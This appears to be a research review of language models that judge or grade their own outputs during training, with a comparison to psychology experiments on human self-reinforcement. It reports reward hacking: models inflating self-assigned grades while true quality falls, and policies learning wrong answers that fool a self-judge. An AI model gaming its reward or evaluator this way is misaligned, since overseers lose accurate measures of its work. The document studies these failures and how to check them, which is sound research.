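Their lemma concerns an agent whose reward depends on an observation of the world, not on the true state of the world. Task actions can affect the observation only by changing the state, as when a better summary gets a better score. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the lemma makes three assumptions:

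1. One action, $a_w$, has an expected reward of 1 in every state.
2. Every task action has an expected reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1.
3. The agent can always choose $a_w$.

A reward $t$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$. By the lemma, $a_w$ is then strictly better than any task action in every state.

For the proof, suppose the agent always chooses $a_w$. It collects $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and no policy can do better because no single reward exceeds 1. An agent that starts with a task action collects at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and, even if it behaves perfectly afterwards, at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ later. The difference is at least

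$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $r_{\text{task}} = 0.8$, for example, wireheading is worth 10 and the task action at most 9.8.

The lemma's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, so the question is whether a given training set-up satisfies them. Self-grading does, because the model can write "1" after any answer, and an honest grade averages less than 1 as long as the model makes mistakes. But the lemma only describes the best policy. It doesn't imply that a training run will find that policy or that the answers will get worse.

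### Paying for the grade and ignoring it

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Each run consisted of 500 rounds of REINFORCE, cycling through 100 examples, in one of three arms:

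- *Control.* The model writes only an answer, and the reward is the true score.
- *Honest.* The model writes an answer and then a grade, but the reward is still the true score.
- *Selfgrade.* The model writes an answer and then a grade, and the grade is the reward.

Comparing Selfgrade only with Control would mix up two effects, because a model might overrate itself whenever someone asks it for a grade. Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts, and both train on the words of the answer and the grade. If grades are more inflated in Selfgrade than in Honest, the cause must be that the grades determine the reward in Selfgrade.

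Despite its name, the Honest arm does not teach the model to grade accurately. Once the model has written its answer, the true score does not depend on the grade that follows, so the updates to the grade's tokens average out to zero. The grades can still shift as a side effect of learning to answer, but this arm mostly shows how overconfident the model was before training.

On summarisation, the reward in the Selfgrade arm rose to about 0.95 while the true score stayed near 0.05, compared with a true score of about 0.20 in the Control arm. Grade inflation was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest, so more than half of it occurred without any incentive. If the Honest arm's summaries were about as good as Control's, its average grade was roughly 0.75, against 0.97 in Selfgrade. Higher grades would then explain about 0.22 of the 0.37 difference in inflation, and worse summaries the other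 0.15. On sentiment and arithmetic, inflation was near zero or negative in the Honest arm but still positive in Selfgrade, at about 0.20 on sentiment.

Mistral-7B kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic in the Selfgrade arm even as it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat wireheading and doing the task as two sources of reward that add up. In this arm, though, a correct answer raises the reward only if it leads the model to write a higher grade. A simpler explanation is that the model could already do much of the arithmetic and little in the training changed that. If all its grades reach 1, the baseline rises to 1 as well, so the updates shrink to zero and training stops changing the answers.

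### How much the experiment isolates

The evidence that the model inflates its grades when they determine the reward is strong, since removing the true score gives it no other reason to raise them. The drop in summary quality is harder to interpret because two things change between Honest and Selfgrade. The model's grade now determines the reward, and the reward no longer contains any outside information. The loss of information alone could explain why the model did worse. A fourth arm, rewarded with grades from a frozen copy of the model in a separate call, would have removed the outside information without giving the model direct control of the reward.

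ROUGE gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference. A score of 0.20 therefore does not mean that one summary in five was good, and 0.75 might be a reasonable grade for a decent summary. Some of the inflation in the Honest arm may come from this mismatch between the two scales. The objection does not apply to the fall from 0.20 to 0.05, because both numbers are ROUGE scores.

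The scale also matters for Africa and Ting's claim that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks. Inflation can't exceed one minus the true score. A model with a true score of 0.05 can inflate its grades by up to 0.95, while one that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate them by at most 0.20. The pattern across tasks may reflect this ceiling as much as the tasks' ambiguity.

### When the grade comes from a separate call

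In most self-rewarding methods, including that of Yuan and colleagues, the rewarded output does not include the judge's words, so the lemma's first assumption fails unless the policy finds some text that the judge accepts on every prompt. The policy can still learn to write wrong answers that the judge mistakes for right ones.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge its own answers in a separate call, without seeing the correct solutions. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, its acceptance rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy had gone from 21% to 20%. In a control that used the answer key to choose the preferred answers, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one point.

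The judge might have become more lenient, or the answers more persuasive. To tell these apart, Zhou froze the starting model and had it judge wrong answers from early and late in training. On a sample of 128 problems, the frozen model accepted 65% of the early wrong answers and 89% of the late ones. The judge was the same both times, so the answers must have changed. Models from other families also accepted more of the late wrong answers: Llama-3.1-8B went from 48% to 57% and Gemma-3-12B from 76% to 92%. So this was reward hacking but not wireheading, and freezing the judge would not have prevented it.

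Zhou got these numbers by making the policy answer tersely with its reasoning switched off, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers that the judge could accept. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points. The outcome also depended on chance. When Gemma-3-12B was both policy and judge, acceptance rose in only three of five runs.

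Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern with ordinary worked solutions. The judges were separate from the policy and frozen, but the smallest one in the table was closely related to it. The policy was fine-tuned from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and this judge is the instruction-tuned model of the same size and family. The figures are percentages at the start of training and after 150 updates.

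| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge of the policy's size (1.5B) | 78 → 99 | 61 → 43 |
| 3B judge | 69 → 90 | 61 → 59 |
| 7B judge | 66 → 78 | 61 → 61 |
| Answer key | – | 61 → 65 |

None of the judges produced a clear lasting gain, and the judge most similar to the policy harmed it the most. Even the 7B judge accepted a solution that correctly calculated three quantities, 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. A smaller policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, did not clearly improve with the answer key either, so its failure to learn is weaker evidence about the judges.

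Changing the judge's instructions can greatly change how often it accepts wrong answers. When Zhou told the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, its acceptance rate for wrong answers fell to 1.2%, compared with 72% when it was told only to recompute the answer. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems as judge, but roughly 20% as a policy in the terse format, so the judge's answers were close to an answer key. This method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. On programming tasks, writing its own answer first made a 1.7B judge worse because most of its solutions were wrong.

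Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, also found that the wording of the judging prompt matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown with a frozen copy as judge and tried four prompts. The policy learned to exploit three of them. With the fourth, the most explicit, it improved by about 20%, the same as with a program that checked the expressions. They had revised the prompt to reduce false acceptances, which they measured with that program. The judge saw no answer key during training, but the researchers had used outside information about its mistakes to choose the prompt.

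The most encouraging result for self-judging comes from a larger model. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to carry out tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A judge wrote criteria for each task and marked which steps met them. The untrained model completed 69.4% of the tasks in the standard test set. Training raised this to 81.1% when the model was its own judge and 85.3% when the judge was GPT-5.4. A run rewarded by AppWorld's own tests reached 80.0%, but it gave each attempt a single score instead of crediting individual steps, so the one-point difference is weak evidence about the source of the reward. The self-judged and GPT-5.4-judged runs used the same method, and the self-judged model scored about four points lower. On a harder test set, the two models had nearly equal average success, but the self-judged model was less reliable. It completed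 36.9% of the tasks in all three attempts, compared with 43.9% for the model judged by GPT-5.4.

### Should the judge change with the policy?

A frozen judge cannot become more lenient, but its mistakes are never corrected, so the policy can learn to exploit them. Updating the judge during training might improve it along with the policy, or might lead it to share the policy's new mistakes.

Direct comparisons are rare. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a system in which one component sets tasks, another solves them and a third judges the solutions. A version with a frozen judge kept up with the full system at first, then fell behind when, according to the paper, the judge could no longer tell good responses from bad. The system's judge is a separate reward model that began as an off-the-shelf checkpoint, not a copy of the policy. The plots end at each method's best checkpoint, so they wouldn't show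 a later collapse.

Simonds and colleagues suspected the same limit in their own work. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on calculus problems it had generated, with a frozen copy of the model as judge. The trained model's score on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, an integration contest, reached 43% and then levelled off. They suggest that updating the judge might have helped, but they did not try it.

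A frozen judge does not always end up overestimating the policy's accuracy, either. In the mathematics runs of Agnihotri and Kapoor, the average reward from the calibrated judge never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the ordinary judge underestimated it by 9 to 13 points. But that judge was far larger than the policy, and the runs lasted only 100 steps. The comparison with Wang's small judges suggests that a judge's ability to recognise errors matters more than whether its weights are frozen.

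Training against a fixed check can make a model worse, even if the check never accepts a wrong answer. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for programs that earn a point for each input on which they eventually output 1. The check counts only the points a program earns within a time limit, and it accepts an update only if that count goes up. Over a series of accepted updates, the measured score can rise from 0 to $k$ while the true score falls from $2k$ to $k$. For example, each update might speed up one slow success enough to meet the time limit and break another that was too slow to count. A longer time limit would reveal the loss. The proof shows that such a sequence can exist, but not that training tends to produce one.

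### Drift without any training

A model's grades can stop tracking quality even when its weights don't change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score college application essays, suggest improvements, and revise the essays, repeating the cycle five times. Human readers scored every draft on the same criteria without seeing earlier drafts. The model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell at the last revision. The exception was grammar and punctuation, for which both sets of scores kept rising.

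When GPT-3.5 judged each draft outside the conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore depended on what else was in the judge's context. It was largest when the author and judge were both given the last three rounds, and became statistically insignificant when they were given different amounts of the history. A judge with fixed weights can thus still change its standards if the prompt includes its earlier verdicts. With GPT-4, the scores were still too high, but human ratings also improved in the later drafts.

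Revision can also reduce accuracy when the task has a right answer. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it repeatedly revised its solutions, while a majority vote over independent attempts became more accurate. Mistakes in an earlier draft bias the next one. GPT-OSS-20B was among the worst affected of the models tested.

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) had seven more recent models write data science projects, grade each other's and their own, and revise twice. On the final versions, the models' grades for their own work averaged about 9 points higher than the grades the other six models gave it. The difference ranged from 37 points higher for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7 points lower for Claude Opus 5.5. Much of this is general leniency or strictness, because the models that overrated their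 own work also tended to give the others high grades. No reward depended on the grades, so these figures correspond to the Honest arm of Africa and Ting's experiment, not to Selfgrade.

The projects got better. Other models gave the final versions an average of 73% when the writers had received feedback and 65% when they had revised without it. The 73% average covers every pairing of writer and grader, and a model graded itself in only seven of the 49, so it does not show how much a model's feedback on its own work helps. Agreement among the graders is also weaker evidence of quality than human ratings would be. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a high-scoring project, and only replacing real data with simulated data substantially changed the marks.

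## Experiments on people who reward themselves

Psychologists compared self-administered and external rewards decades before anyone trained a language model on its own grades. They use *self-reinforcement* to mean taking a freely available reward only after meeting a standard. B. F. Skinner, the behaviourist whom later researchers usually credit with the idea, was not sure in 1953 that it would work. He imagined a man who denies himself company until he has finished a job, and thought it would not be surprising if this did not make him more likely to do such a job again. Speidel (1972), in *The Reinforcement Effects of Contingent Self-Reward*, reviewed early attempts to test whether self-reinforcement works and ran a new experiment.

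Some of these experiments measured how much work people did, and others measured whether people learned to give correct answers. A reward can keep someone working without giving them any information. Finding that self-generated and external rewards work equally well on a chore is therefore only weak evidence that they would do so on tasks where the learner has to find out what is correct.

### Children who set their own standard

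In an experiment by Bandura and Perloff (1967), which Speidel describes, children turned a crank on a wheel, unsupervised and free to stop whenever they liked. Those in the self-reward group chose how many turns they would do for each token. When they reached that number, a chime rang and they pressed a button to get the token. Each child in the external-reward group was *yoked* to a child in the self-reward group, which here means that both needed the same number of turns for a token. The yoked child's token simply arrived. (In a stricter kind of yoking, a learner receives another learner's rewards whatever it does itself. Here the tokens still depended on the child's own cranking.)

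The experiment also had three control groups. One got its tokens before starting, another chose standards but got no tokens, and the third had neither standards nor tokens. Both reward groups cranked significantly more than any of the controls. The most useful comparison is with the children who set standards without tokens, because it suggests that having a goal was not enough to produce the extra cranking.

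Speidel considers this the only laboratory study of its time that clearly supports self-reward, but points out two features that kept the children honest. A chime signalled when to take a token, and at the end the children handed their tokens to an experimenter, who gave them the actual reward only weeks later. The children chose the standard, but the apparatus measured their work, so they could not overrate it. Among the boys, those with external rewards also cranked more than those who rewarded themselves.

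In *Effects of reinforcement on children's academic behavior*, Felixbrod and O'Leary (1973) used a similar design for schoolwork. One group of children set their own standards for earning a reward, a yoked group had the same standards imposed on them, and a third group got no reward. The children who set their own standards did more work than those without rewards, and self-set standards were no less effective than imposed ones. But over six sessions, with nobody watching, the children who set their own standards gradually lowered them.

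Yoked experiments can't show how that leniency affects the amount of work done. Suppose a child starts by requiring 20 problems for each reward and by the last session requires only 10. The yoked partner's requirement also falls from 20 to 10. A teacher who kept it at 20 might have got more work out of the partner, or less if the partner gave up, but the design includes no such teacher. It tests only whether it matters who chooses the standard when both children have the same one. When a model judges its own outputs during training, much of the worry is that the standard will change.

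### Where the standard comes from

How generously people reward themselves can depend heavily on how others have treated them. In another experiment that Speidel reviews, Kanfer and Marston (1963) asked people to identify stimuli that were supposedly too faint or brief to notice. There were no stimuli, so nobody could know the answer. The experimenter encouraged one group to say they were right and gladly gave them reward chips, but told the other group to be very confident before asking for a chip and gave chips only grudgingly. By the end of training, the first group claimed to be correct and asked for a chip on 58% of trials, and the second on 0.2%. The first group also rewarded themselves more often on a different task afterwards.

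Children also learn standards by watching others. Bandura and Kupers (1964) had children watch someone play a bowling game and take a reward after either high or low scores. When the children played, they rewarded themselves for similar scores. A self-imposed standard can therefore contain much outside information. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues' model learned to grade from human-ranked examples before it graded its own responses.

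The habit of working before taking a reward can also break down suddenly. Mahoney and Bandura (1972) trained pigeons to peck before eating by removing the food whenever a bird tried to eat first. Two of the birds kept pecking first for more than 800 trials after the food became freely available. Another bird stopped pecking and just ate once the researchers had gradually raised its requirement to nine pecks per meal.

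### A film in return for arithmetic

Speidel wanted to test self-reward in adults, without a chime to signal when the reward was due and without tokens to hand in. Forty-five university students, fifteen in each of three groups, did simple addition problems for as long as they wished:

- *Self-reward.* Students chose one of three schedules: 100 problems for 5 minutes of a televised detective film, 150 for 7½ minutes, or 200 for 10. They kept their own count and pressed a button when they had earned some film.
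- *Experimenter reward.* Each student worked on the schedule that a self-reward student had chosen, and the film came on automatically.
- *Control.* Students got rest breaks in place of the film.

Speidel stopped anyone who reached 900 problems.

| | Control | Self-reward | Experimenter reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of problems completed | 528 | 723 | 827 |
| Students who reached the 900 limit (of 15) | 2 | 9 | 12 |
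| Seconds per problem, trial page | 4.80 | 4.18 | 4.70 |
| Seconds per problem, experiment | 5.30 | 4.54 | 4.67 |
| Average rating of the film (−3 to +3) | – | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Both reward groups did significantly more problems than the control group, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Neither reward had a detectable effect on speed. The self-reward students worked fastest, but they had also been fastest on the trial page, before any group knew about films or breaks.

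The students who rewarded themselves liked the film somewhat less, though this difference was not significant either. Speidel suggests the groups may have differed in taste from the start, or the film may have lost some of its appeal when people had to give it to themselves. If the second explanation is right, the same reward is worth less when it is self-administered, which could not happen to a number in a REINFORCE update.

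Rewards also did not work reliably in this setting. In a pilot study just before final examinations, even the experimenter's reward did not significantly increase the number of problems students completed.

### What "no significant difference" can support

Speidel's result does not establish that the two rewards are equivalent. The experimenter-reward group completed an average of 103 more problems than the self-reward group, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the spread of the scores, is about −58 to +264. The self-reward group completed 196 more problems than the control group. The data are therefore compatible with self-reward being slightly better than the experimenter's reward, and also with the experimenter's reward having more than twice the effect of self-reward.

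An experiment of this size had little chance of detecting a moderate difference. If the true gap were 100 problems, close to what Speidel observed, groups of fifteen would produce a significant result less than a quarter of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 75 students per group. Showing that the rewards are nearly equivalent, meaning within 50 problems of each other (about a quarter of the self-reward effect), would require even more. Even if the true gap were zero, an experiment would need roughly 330 students per group to have an 80% chance of showing this at the usual 5% level.

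The limit of 900 problems adds to the uncertainty, because we don't know how long 21 of the 30 rewarded students would have continued without it. If those rewarded by the experimenter would have gone on longer, the true gap is larger than the table shows. The limit also makes the interval above approximate, since the calculation assumes that scores can vary freely. After adjustment for initial speed, the experimenter-reward group also worked slightly faster than the self-reward group, and Speidel notes that the boys in Bandura and Perloff's experiment showed the same order. These differences are weak evidence that external reward works somewhat better.

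The result that self-reward beats no reward is better supported, with an interval of about 35 to 357 problems. But besides the film, the control students differed from the others in having no schedule to complete and in getting their breaks without warning. Some of the benefit may have come from having a target.

### When people judge their own answers

Several experiments come closer to self-judging because the learner had to decide whether an answer was right. Marston and Kanfer (1963) had people pick the correct nonsense syllable from each of several sets, and a light came on after a correct choice. After the participants had learned some of the answers, the researchers split them into three groups. The first continued to get the light, the second turned it on themselves whenever they thought they were correct, and the third stopped getting it without explanation. The first group kept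 improving, the second stayed at the same level, and the third got worse.

This is roughly what we would expect if self-generated rewards can preserve knowledge but not supply new answers. Speidel has a simpler explanation for the difference between the last two groups. People whose light suddenly stops may conclude that their answers have become wrong and start looking for a new rule, whereas people who take over the switch have reason to carry on as before. Marston (1964) later included a group that lost the light but had instructions to continue in the same way, and found no differences between the groups. Although not an exact replication, the study suggests that people may keep up their performance without any reward as long as they don't think the task has changed.

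In an experiment by Kanfer and Duerfeldt (1967), self-reward even appeared to work better than external reward. People learned to tell geometric figures apart, and a light marked "correct" came on 60% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Some then took control of the light, while others kept receiving it at random. When the light stopped for everyone, the people who had controlled it gave about 7% more correct answers than the others.

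The external light carried no information about whether an answer was right, since it came on after 60% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones. Under the two-answer formula, such a reward does not favour the correct answer. The people with the switch turned the light on somewhat more often when they were right. Speidel objects that this alone could explain their advantage, and adds that the groups did not differ significantly while the light was in use. An informative self-generated reward should work better than an uninformative external one, so the experiment is no evidence that the source of a reward matters in itself.

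In Montgomery and Parton (1970), people pressed one of three buttons in response to one of five colours and never learned whether they were right. When they believed they were, they pulled a lever, and some also took a penny. Over time, they became more likely to repeat choices they had rewarded and less likely to repeat choices they had not.

This resembles sharpening, but Speidel points out that the experiment had no group without self-reward, so people may simply have settled into habits. The rate at which people repeated rewarded choices also differed from the expected rate by only 0.02. Someone who feels sure of a choice is likely to reward it and to make it again, even if the reward has no effect.

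### Private rewards and public goals

By 1972, therapists and teachers were using self-reward, although Speidel judged that research only weakly supported the claim that it strengthens behaviour. Many of the applied studies combined it with other influences. When Rehm and Marston (1969) had shy male students award themselves points for approaching women socially, a therapist reviewed the points with them and praised their progress. In Glynn's (1970) study of ninth-grade history and geography lessons, pupils who decided their own token rewards and pupils whose rewards the experimenter decided both did better than the control groups. But the pupils seem to have exchanged their tokens in front of a teacher, and the advantage was no longer significant when Glynn withdrew the tokens and then brought them back.

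Dummy treatments could expose some of these influences, as random rewards do for language models. Weingaertner (1969) gave patients with schizophrenia a device to shock themselves with when they hallucinated. They improved no more than patients who carried a dummy box or patients who had no treatment. This was self-punishment, so it is only indirect evidence about self-reward.

*Self-reinforcement effects* (Hayes, Rosenfarb and colleagues, 1985) tested whether the benefit depends on other people knowing about the goal. On a studying task, self-reinforcement worked only when it was public, meaning that others knew the students' goals and the rules for earning rewards. Taking the reward added nothing to the effect of the public procedure. The researchers ask in their subtitle whether self-reinforcement effects are "an artifact of social standard setting". On this view, the reward is incidental,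 and students work to avoid falling short of a goal that others know about.

A similar experiment on children's fear of the dark also found that treatment worked better when the children thought someone else would know about it. Rosenfarb and Hayes (1984), in *Social standard setting*, treated the children with encouraging self-statements or by having them watch a model. They told some children that the experimenter would know which treatment they had received, and led others to believe that nobody could know. After treatment, the first group tolerated the dark for an average of 50 seconds longer, while the second group's average fell by 2 seconds. Neither treatment involved self-reward, but the result shows how much the effect of an apparently private technique can depend on believing that someone else knows about it.

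One possible objection to the 1985 result is that the rewards were too weak to affect studying, however students received them. Hayes, Munt and colleagues (1986) addressed this in two experiments, reported in *The effect of feedback and self reinforcement instructions on studying performance*. In the first, a self-reinforcement procedure helped students study only if they also received external feedback. It made no difference whether the students actually set a rule for earning the reward or checked that they had followed it, and goal-setting seemed to be what mattered. In the second, rewards of the same kind did strengthen studying in similar students when someone else delivered them.

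Together, these results are the clearest human evidence against equivalence, since the same kind of reward worked when it came from outside but added no detectable benefit when students gave it to themselves. However, the two findings come from separate experiments, and the second is a failure to find a difference, so it needs the same caution as the tie in Speidel's study.

The explanation from public goals also has to account for why Bandura and Perloff's children cranked more with tokens than with self-chosen standards alone. The tokens may have worked partly by making performance public, because a child who handed the experimenter a pile of tokens also revealed how much work they had done, while a child who only set a standard had no such record. In Speidel's experiment, too, the experimenter knew which schedule the self-reward students had chosen, and a buzzer sounded in the experimenter's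 room when they pressed the film button. Some psychologists go further and dispute that self-reinforcement is reinforcement at all.

### Learning from one's own confidence

Other research studies people who improve without external reward or feedback. This is common in *perceptual learning*, where practice makes people better at distinguishing faint visual patterns, for example. Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, propose that people supply their own feedback by monitoring how sure they are of each decision. This self-monitoring is much closer to a confidence reward than to a child taking tokens, because nobody has to choose a standard or resist a treat.

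In theories of learning from rewards, the important quantity is the *prediction error*, the difference between the reward someone gets and the reward they expected. A prediction error for confidence replaces both terms:

$$\delta = c - \bar{c},$$

where $c$ is the confidence someone feels in the current decision and $\bar{c}$ is the confidence they expected to feel. This has the same form as the bracket $R - b$ in REINFORCE. If someone expects to be 70% sure and turns out to be 90% sure, the error is +0.2, and whatever they did to reach that decision becomes stronger. If they are only 50% sure, it becomes weaker.

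Guggenmos and colleagues measured brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging while people did a visual task and reported their confidence. Activity in the *mesolimbic* system, a network that uses the chemical messenger dopamine, tracked both expected confidence and the prediction error. Earlier studies had found very similar activity for external rewards. According to *The value of confidence*, later imaging studies consistently found confidence signals in the same network. That paper extends the idea from perception to learning which options are valuable without feedback.

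Two signals can use the same brain regions without being equivalent, just as an agreement reward and an answer key can be used with the same training algorithm without being equivalent. Brain activity that tracks confidence also doesn't show that confidence causes the learning, since people can improve at some tasks just by seeing the stimuli repeatedly. *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals* mentions this alternative, and notes that people can improve without being told whether they were right but learn faster when they are told. External feedback therefore has the advantage if equivalence means equal performance after a fixed amount of practice.

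How much people improve without feedback should depend on how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which psychologists call *metacognitive* ability. Suppose one person feels sure of 80% of their correct answers and 40% of their wrong ones, while another feels sure of 65% and 60%. If feeling sure acts as a reward of 1 and both people are right equally often, then by the two-answer formula, the first person's push towards the correct answer is eight times as strong as the second's. Someone who felt sure more often when wrong than when right would learn the wrong answers.

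*Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* reports that people who were better at judging their own accuracy also learned better which cues go with which stimuli. To show why this matters, the paper gives the example of a radiologist looking for tumours in mammograms, who can get a definite answer only after surgery and may have to judge many more images before then. The evidence is a correlation, though, and attention could produce it without any learning from confidence. A person who concentrates will probably be better both at noticing the cues and at knowing when they have made a mistake.

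## How self-judgement in models differs from self-reinforcement in people

Some behaviourists deny that people can reinforce their own behaviour, no matter how well self-reward programmes work. Their objections concern who decides whether the person has earned the reward, and what stops the person from taking it unearned. Both questions also apply to language models that score their own work, but often have different answers there.

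### Bandura's conditions

Bandura, in *Social Learning Theory*, describes people who set a standard for their own performance, reward themselves when they reach it, and deny themselves freely available rewards when they fall short. A textbook summary, WisdmLabs' *The Self-Regulation Process*, turns his view into three conditions:

1. The person has a clear standard for how much to do and how well.
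2. The person controls the reward.
3. The person goes without the reward after missing the standard.

Suppose a student allows herself an episode of a series after reading ten pages. She meets all three conditions if she could watch it at any time but goes without on a day when she reads only six. If her flatmate kept the remote control, this would be ordinary external reinforcement.

People can reward themselves with satisfaction rather than a treat. Bandura's example is an author who revises a manuscript until it satisfies them, with nobody there to approve each sentence. He holds that an action usually has two consequences, the person's own reaction and an external outcome, and that these can conflict. For example, people who are paid well for work they despise may keep doing it, but without enthusiasm.

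The third condition is the hardest to explain. Skinner's *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) points out that the person could drop the work at any moment and take the reward, so a theory has to explain why they don't. Bandura agrees that this is the main puzzle. In his experiment with Perloff, no child chose the lowest of the four standards, and about half chose the highest. A third of the children later raised their standard without increasing their reward for meeting it.

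Bandura can only guess at the reason, because the experiment was not designed to find it. He suggests that the children had probably been criticised in the past for being pleased with poor work, and that they expected to feel bad about a reward they hadn't deserved. On this account, people hold back when the self-reproach they expect outweighs the extra reward. Bandura adds that other people help to keep standards high by praising and honouring those who demand a lot of themselves and criticising those who reward themselves for little.

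### Is it reinforcement?

Catania objected in 1975 that the term "self-reinforcement" misdescribes what happens. On his account, the student has learned to tell whether her own behaviour meets the standard, which behaviourists call discriminating one's own behaviour. Outside consequences, such as grades or a parent's disapproval, keep her from watching the episode early. Saying that she reinforces her own reading leaves out these consequences, which are the main influences on her behaviour.

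Goldiamond (1976) argues in *Self-reinforcement* that a reinforcement contingency presupposes a judge who is independent of the learner. In the laboratory a machine decides whether the learner has met the requirement, and in a school examination a teacher decides, but in self-reinforcement the learner decides. He does not think that delivering the reward to oneself makes self-reinforcement distinctive, because every kind of reinforcement depends on what the learner does.

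Goldiamond's objection applies better to Speidel's experiment than to Bandura and Perloff's. Speidel's students kept their own count of addition problems. In Bandura and Perloff's experiment, the apparatus counted the turns, so the count was independent of the participants.

In his 1976 reply, Bandura still accepted, as he had in his earlier book, that outside rewards partly sustain self-reward. But he treated what keeps people to their standards as a separate question from whether rewarding themselves affects what they do. A habit can depend on other people's approval and still have effects of its own.

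The argument was still going two decades later, when Catania (1995), in *Higher-order behavior classes*, accused Bandura of repeating arguments that critics had refuted when he first made them. In Catania's view, Bandura confuses phenomena with theories about them and neglects how consequences select behaviour over a person's lifetime, much as natural selection shapes a species. He even calls Bandura's position a kind of creationism. These objections are conceptual and don't settle whether a self-administered reward has any effect of its own.

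Both sides accept that people sometimes withhold rewards they could take, and that outside influences help them to do so. Bandura's remaining claim is that the self-administered reward adds something beyond the goal and the approval. Hayes and colleagues' experiment on studying is evidence against this, since taking the reward added nothing to a public goal. In their second, applied experiment, setting goals was effective by itself. The extra cranking by Bandura and Perloff's token group supports the claim, unless the tokens worked by making the children's effort public. Goldiamond's objection applies either way, because a learner who decides when the standard is met can also relax it.

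### Who does what in training

The table compares Bandura's case with two of the set-ups for language models.

| | Person who self-reinforces | Policy with a self-judge | Policy whose written grade is the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The person, largely from other people's example | Usually the developer, in the judging prompt or rubric | The developer asks for a grade, but the reward doesn't depend on any standard |
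| Who evaluates? | The person | The policy or a copy of it | The policy, in the same output |
| Who delivers the reward? | The person | The training program | The training program |
| Can the learner get it unearned? | Yes, at any moment | Only with an output that the judge overrates | Yes, by writing a high grade |
| What does the reward do? | Motivates the person, if they want it | Enters a formula that changes the weights | Enters a formula that changes the weights |
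| What keeps the evaluation strict? | Expected self-reproach and other people's reactions | The judge's ability, and any outside checks | Nothing in the reward |

The row on delivery shows why "self-rewarding" is a misleading name for most of these methods: the policy evaluates its own answers, but something outside it delivers the reward. Suppose the policy answers 17 × 24 and a self-judge writes "4 out of 5". A program reads the 4 and subtracts a baseline, and the optimiser (the part of the program that changes the weights) makes the answer more or less likely. The policy never holds a reward that it could take early or go without, so Bandura's second and third conditions don't apply. The closest human arrangement is a pupil who marks her own exercises while a teacher hands out tokens according to the marks.

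Goldiamond's objection is about who judges the answer, so it still applies when a program delivers the reward but the judge is not independent of the learner. A reward for agreeing with the majority answer has the same weakness, though less obviously, because the policy's own samples determine that answer.

If reinforcement requires an independent judge, then strictly speaking a model that judges its own outputs isn't being reinforced. Its weights still change, so Goldiamond's point is more useful as a warning about what such a model will learn than as an argument that it can't learn.

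Independence also comes in degrees. A policy judged by a frozen copy of itself can't loosen the grading standard during training, but any errors in the judge remain.

### Free access without restraint

The set-up in which the written grade is the reward is closer to Bandura's description of self-reinforcement. The policy can give itself full marks for any answer, much as the student can watch her series without having read anything. But self-reinforcement in people consists largely of withholding the reward until they have earned it, and training works against this restraint in the policy.

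Before reinforcement learning, a model may well grade some of its answers modestly, perhaps because it has learned from text in which people do so. Suppose it gives itself 0.6 half the time and 0.9 half the time, with a baseline of 0.75. REINFORCE then weights the update by −0.15 after each modest grade and +0.15 after each generous one, so modest grades become rarer whether or not they were accurate. For a person, self-reproach would make a generous grade less rewarding, but Africa and Ting's reward includes no such penalty.

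A developer could add an outside check. Psychologists have done something similar with people who keep records of their own behaviour. In *Component analysis of a self‐monitoring intervention for increasing task engagement*, people with developmental disabilities recorded whether they were working each time a timer sounded, and the experimenter checked their records. In one condition, they earned a reward for recording accurately. In another, they earned it only if they were also working.

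For a model, the check need not cover every answer. Suppose the reward for the grade's tokens is the grade $g$, but on a random tenth of the outputs an outside checker finds the true score $s$ (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) and subtracts $50(g-s)^2$. If answers of a certain kind are correct with probability $p$, the average reward for giving them the grade $g$ is

$$g - 5\,\bigl[p(1-g)^2 + (1-p)g^2\bigr],$$

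which is highest at $g = p + 0.1$, as long as that doesn't exceed 1. Answers that are right 60% of the time would get a grade of 0.7, where without the checks the best grade would be 1. The occasional check has a role like the one Bandura gives to praise and criticism, which keep people to their standards without following every act of self-reward.

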